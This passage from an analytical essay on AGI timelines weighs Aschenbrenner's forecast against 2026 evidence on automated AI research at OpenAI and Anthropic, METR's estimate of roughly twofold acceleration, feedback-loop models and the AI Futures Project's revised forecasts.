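| Bell curve, centre 10, deviation 3 | 5% | 25% | 3% | 15 years |

The first and third priors give the same chance for 2027 but quite different chances afterwards. The last prior is centred close to Davidson's median for AGI, which is 9.7 orders of magnitude above GPT-4 on the conversion used here. It gives a 5 percent chance by the end of 2027, a tenth of what the first prior gives.

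Aschenbrenner's conclusion is more modest than the slogan "this decade or bust." He says that the single most likely year for AGI should fall later this decade or so. That holds under most of these changes, including the last prior, which gives 2030 a 9 percent chance and no later year more than 3 percent. But the later years, though individually unlikely, add up to a 75 percent chance that AGI comes after 2030. The slogan is therefore fair about the most likely timing but gives a poor idea of the chance that AGI arrives by then.

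A long wait after a failure is less certain. In Davidson's simulations, AI does part of the research well before it can do all of it, which could keep effective compute growing after spending levels off. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. But a prior over compute can't represent the possibility that automated research requires a missing idea, in which case the wait depends on when somebody has it.

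### Whether research judgement improves with exam scores

All these approaches assume that one quantity measures progress from schoolwork to research. Exams are a doubtful guide to the later part of that range. Exam questions have answers, and someone else has chosen them. A researcher has to find a question worth months of work, notice when an experiment is failing for an uninteresting reason, and decide when to stop. Many people with excellent exam results never become good researchers.

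Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a test of research judgement at Anthropic. The company picked cases in which its researchers thought they had taken a wrong direction, and Claude Mythos suggested a better one 64 percent of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, Mythos's suggestion was better only 20 percent of the time. If those rates apply to bad and good decisions in general, the researchers would have to choose badly in over two thirds of cases for Mythos to beat them more than half the time. AI systems judged which direction was better, and they knew how each project had turned out.

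Still, 20 percent is some progress, since nobody expected GPT-4 to advise Anthropic's researchers at all. Kwa treats early research taste as an extension of the planning that coding already requires, so it would improve along with coding. The AI Futures Project models it separately but also expects it to rise with effective compute. Neither has much data, so they disagree mostly about how different research taste is from coding.

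A result in mathematics suggests that a model can sometimes make up for weaker judgement by searching more. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry. According to Wiblin, the model listed possible ways to disprove the conjecture and tried them until one worked. Few mathematicians had tried to refute the conjecture because most believed it, and the proof needed a technique from a distant branch of mathematics.

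This kind of search takes more compute in AI research than in mathematics, because a dead end may use up a training run on thousands of chips rather than just the tokens in a failed proof. Good judgement is valuable to an AI company largely because it reduces the number of experiments needed, so a model that made up for poor judgement by trying everything would be limited by the shortage of compute.

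### Whether progress depends on checkable answers

Wiblin thinks the strongest case for doubting that full automation is near rests on the fact that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Models excel at clear, structured tasks, but most jobs are far messier, and the effects of a decision may take months or years to appear. He expects models to improve more slowly at that kind of work.

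Even within software engineering, AIs can do much longer tasks when a computer can easily check the work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that time horizons on easily checked software tasks are about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood had expected a factor of 4. At the first jump's rate, a factor of 20 corresponds to roughly 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. A forecaster who sets the threshold using easily checked tasks will therefore think automated research is much closer than one who uses messier tasks will.

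The contrast is sharper between single tasks and whole jobs. In September 2025, the best models beat experienced professionals about 40 percent of the time on GDPval, a set of well-defined computer tasks from 44 occupations. By July 2026, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5 percent of the time, though the graders were now AIs instead of people. But on AA-Briefcase, which requires a month of work with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands, Fable fully completed a task only about 3 percent of the time.

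Reliability is part of the problem. Wiblin reports a rule of thumb at METR that a model that succeeds half the time on a group of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help with the tasks it sometimes completes. A company can't dismiss its researchers while the model can't do a third of their tasks.

The best reply is that AI research contains an unusual amount of checkable work. A computer can measure whether a change makes training faster or reduces prediction error, and companies have strong reasons to build more such tests. Partial automation would also help, because people could concentrate on the remaining tasks. If AI takes over a share x of the tasks and is never the bottleneck, output can rise to as much as 1 / (1 − x) times its previous level. Automating 80 percent would multiply output by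 up to five, if the company had enough compute for the extra experiments. That could make progress much faster, although it isn't the complete replacement that Aschenbrenner forecast. The rest of the world may also change more slowly than research does. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, regard AI as transformative but argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on progress in capabilities.

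It is also unclear whether the gap between checkable and messy work is growing, because models have improved at messy work too. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business, final balances rose in a year from about $1,000 to $10,000. The benchmark's makers think a good human player could exceed $60,000. Wiblin points out that there is no common unit for comparing such gains with gains in coding. One could therefore describe the same results as a widening gap or as rapid catching up.

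### How much of the conclusion rests on unhobbling

Aschenbrenner's third step requires an agent, and his count of effective compute doesn't include the three changes needed to produce one, which are onboarding (learning the company's work), thinking for longer and using a computer. These changes have no trend line, but his conclusion depends on them just as much as on the hundred-thousandfold increase in effective compute, the most precise-looking number in the essay.

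He can fairly answer that two of the three have largely happened. Models now reason at length and operate computers, and both came sooner than a sceptic in 2024 would have guessed. Onboarding is harder to judge. A new employee retains what they learn from each week's work, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes or whatever fits in its input. Kokotajlo considers this inability to keep learning one of the two most plausible limits of current methods, along with models' need for far more data than people to learn the same thing.

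He isn't sure that either limit would prevent automated research. Companies could update a model's parameters often, train it in many more practice environments and let it learn from the work of every deployed copy at once. The model could also manage large collections of notes. If these substitutes work, an automated researcher may need little more than larger versions of today's systems. If they don't, more orders of magnitude of effective compute would produce a better expert that still starts each project as a newcomer.

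## How much AI research was automated by late 2026

Every threshold for an automated researcher involves guessing how much effective compute one would need. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have published evidence of how much of their own research AI already does, which is more direct than a compute threshold. METR has made an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models as a result.

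### What OpenAI's agents can finish

In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, November 2026). Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed on 75 percent of those that involved complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

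A success rate of 46 percent doesn't mean that AI does 46 percent of the research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The rate understates agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents get better, and it overstates how much of the job AI could do if researchers keep the hardest parts for themselves. They do seem to keep some parts, since high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what agents wrote in August, according to an earlier report that OpenAI published under the same title in September.

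For that earlier report, OpenAI measured success with an AI classifier that reviewed researchers' sessions with agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person, and looked for evidence of the outcome. OpenAI left out sessions where the outcome was unclear, which probably favours the agents, since tasks with clear outcomes tend to be easy to check and agents are good at those. Even so, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to intervene at least once.

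Until June, AI agents across OpenAI's research organisation ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. The median researcher was then using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the November report puts the figure at $2,400. But running time and spending don't measure results. The number of experiments per researcher was higher in August than in any other month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but OpenAI had many more chips by then, so the increase can't all be attributed to AI.

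OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's date. The system it describes would work under human supervision, which is less than Aschenbrenner forecast.

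### Task counts, code and surveys at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, counts kinds of research task instead of measuring success rates. In August, Claude led the work on 26 percent of the 378 kinds covered and had fully automated none. The count gives a kind of task that fills half of a researcher's week the same weight as one that comes up twice a year, so the 26 percent can't be converted directly into a share of the work.

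The amount of code is a cruder measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. A simple version of this reasoning treats research output as a product of coding and everything else, each raised to a power that reflects its importance. If coding has a weight of one third, eight times as much code raises output by:

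8^(1/3) = 2

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much now as it was before agents wrote most code. If agents write longer code for the same job, the true factor is smaller. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos in April, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of 1.4 at the start of 2026 and 1.6 by spring.

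Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that they informally report being about 12 times as fast with the company's internal models. Such reports deserve caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that the results provided little evidence about risk because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

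In a November test outside the AI companies, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI scores.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of progress. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

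METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that, for well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is very uncertain about this figure and would not be surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9.

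When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors, as it was on Epoch AI's index in the first half of 2026.

The scores of newer, unreleased models make it harder to dismiss the acceleration as a single jump. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

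METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but says this guess is very uncertain. Other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause.

Readers can't check the 80 percent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Anthropic says it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The published evidence therefore supports an acceleration on Anthropic's index fairly well, but supports the claim about its cause much less.

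Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In its public report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but still less than twofold. In a private version of the report, it gave a central estimate of just under 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

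The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold, if AI is plausibly the cause. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" that threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

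### What a doubling requires

Aschenbrenner's count helps explain why a twofold acceleration is a large claim. Effective compute grows by c + g orders of magnitude a year, where c comes from training compute and g from better algorithms. If AI speeds up research but not the construction of data centres, all of the acceleration has to come from g. With the growth in the largest training runs since GPT-4 and Aschenbrenner's rate for algorithms:

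old pace: 0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05

double pace: 0.55 + 1.55 = 2.1

Algorithmic progress would have to become about 3 times as fast, or about 2.5 times as fast if algorithms were already improving tenfold a year, as Ho guesses. Cotra gets the same range before allowing for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

Researchers would have to speed up by even more, because finding better algorithms also takes experiments, and AI does not supply the chips for those. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

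pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the pace then takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to sustain the new pace grows over time. Cotra estimates that it reaches perhaps 10 times after several months, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the calculation is rough and the survey may be too optimistic.

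Others convert labour speed-ups into overall progress at quite different rates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fivefold speed-up in labour would double overall progress, and takes the AI Futures Project's model to imply that doubling would require about eightfold. Anthropic had claimed that doubling progress would take a speed-up roughly ten times as large as the one it observed, or about 40-fold. By that standard, a 12-fold speed-up would fall well short of doubling the pace. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI research is accelerating is therefore about how much extra labour helps when compute is scarce.

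A tenfold speed-up also requires that the work AI doesn't help with, such as meetings, decisions and waiting for results, take up less than a tenth of the old working week. OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempt alone, so a tenfold speed-up seems doubtful there unless researchers can fix the failures very quickly.

### What happens to the straight line

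Aschenbrenner extended the old rate of algorithmic progress to the end of 2027 and expected AI to transform AI research only once it could do all of it. If METR is right, AI was already changing the rate more than a year before then. The 14 months from November 2026 to the end of 2027 would add about 1.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute at the old pace of 1.05 a year, and about 2.4 at twice that pace.

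The two inputs, compute and algorithmic progress, also stop being independent. A company needs chips to run its AI researchers as well as to train models and test ideas, so a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress too. OpenAI's figures suggest that compute is already scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and the chips allocated to the affected experiments fell by 59 percent in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop, so they seem to have had plenty of other experiments waiting.

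Nobody knows whether the faster rate will last, so extending it as a new straight line doesn't solve the problem. A one-time improvement, such as reasoning models or an unusually large training run, raises capability and may speed up progress for a while, but it doesn't produce the next improvement. In a self-reinforcing loop, better models do more of the research, which produces still better models sooner.

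Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and L the research labour of people and AI together, with compute held fixed:

growth rate of A ∝ L^λ / A^β

The constant λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder each further improvement is to find. Suppose that better algorithms also increase the labour AI can supply, so that L grows in proportion to A^γ. Then:

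growth rate of A ∝ A^(γλ − β)

If γλ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If γλ is smaller, improvements still help, but progress gradually slows unless the company adds compute or people. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop a further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

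### How to tell a jump from a loop

The first few months of data won't be enough to tell a feedback loop from a steady, faster pace. The table shows how many orders of magnitude of effective compute a company would gain, starting today, in three invented cases. In the first, a jump has just ended and progress returns to one order of magnitude a year. In the second, progress continues at two a year. In the third, progress starts at two a year and its speed doubles with every two orders of magnitude gained.

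| Time from today | Back to the old pace | Steady faster pace | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

After three months, the loop is 0.05 orders of magnitude ahead of the steady pace. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 brought 5 to 9 ECI points per order of magnitude, and at that rate the lead is less than half a point, far too little to detect. Epoch AI had the same difficulty in its April test for an acceleration. After a year, the gap is 7 to 13 points. The formula for the loop reaches infinity after 17 months, which is unrealistic because chips and experiments take time.

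Evidence about what causes progress could show sooner than more scores whether AI is speeding up its own development. If it is, progress should speed up after researchers start using a stronger model, even when compute grows at its usual rate. To check this, outsiders would need to know when each internal model came into use, how much compute went into training and experiments, and how much better the next models were at a given amount of training compute. Anthropic's September report includes part of this information, a measure of how the company divides its compute.

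A second kind of evidence is pretraining loss, the error in predicting text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its loss trend in November, going back to GPT-3.5, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's in December. Both companies are considering using loss to set limits on how fast they advance, but it could also help test for a loop. Post-training for particular benchmarks can't improve pretraining loss, and if loss at a given level of compute fell faster, pretraining methods or data would have to be improving faster. A graph of loss over time can't show this unless the company also gives the compute for each model. Pretraining loss also misses gains from post-training, where recent progress has been fastest.

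Discoveries would be another check, since they don't depend on a company's choice of benchmarks. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for signs of acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Discoveries in algorithms are the closest to what Aschenbrenner counts, but companies keep their best algorithms secret.

### The AI Futures Project's November forecasts

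METR's estimate changed some forecasts within days. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's forecasts had hardly moved and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down substantially. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

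Lifland and colleagues attribute 80 percent of METR's twofold acceleration to AI and estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). In August, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The estimated speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

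| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

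The last method gives the earliest date partly because it lets automation speed up further progress. Runs that reach a speed-up of 1.7 also tend to have AI whose research taste already matched the median researcher's in September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also require the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May, the date moves later, because the speed-up grows more slowly in the remaining runs.

The forecast dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on information from Anthropic, which supplied the index behind METR's estimate, the data on automation and the reports from staff. If Anthropic's progress in the past year was unusually fast, several of the forecasts are too early. Mowshowitz quotes a similar extrapolation by Todd, also based on Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year.

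Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusions, and they call their analysis of why the old model failed highly preliminary. The most aggressive version of that model gave the measured result less than a 4 percent chance, which is a reason to change the model and to check whether the measurement is too high. If the acceleration is 1.4, as in METR's comparison across all developers, and AI accounts for 80 percent of it, AI has made progress about 1.3 times as fast. At METR's low figure of 1.3, AI's contribution is about 1.2. Both are within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for 2026.
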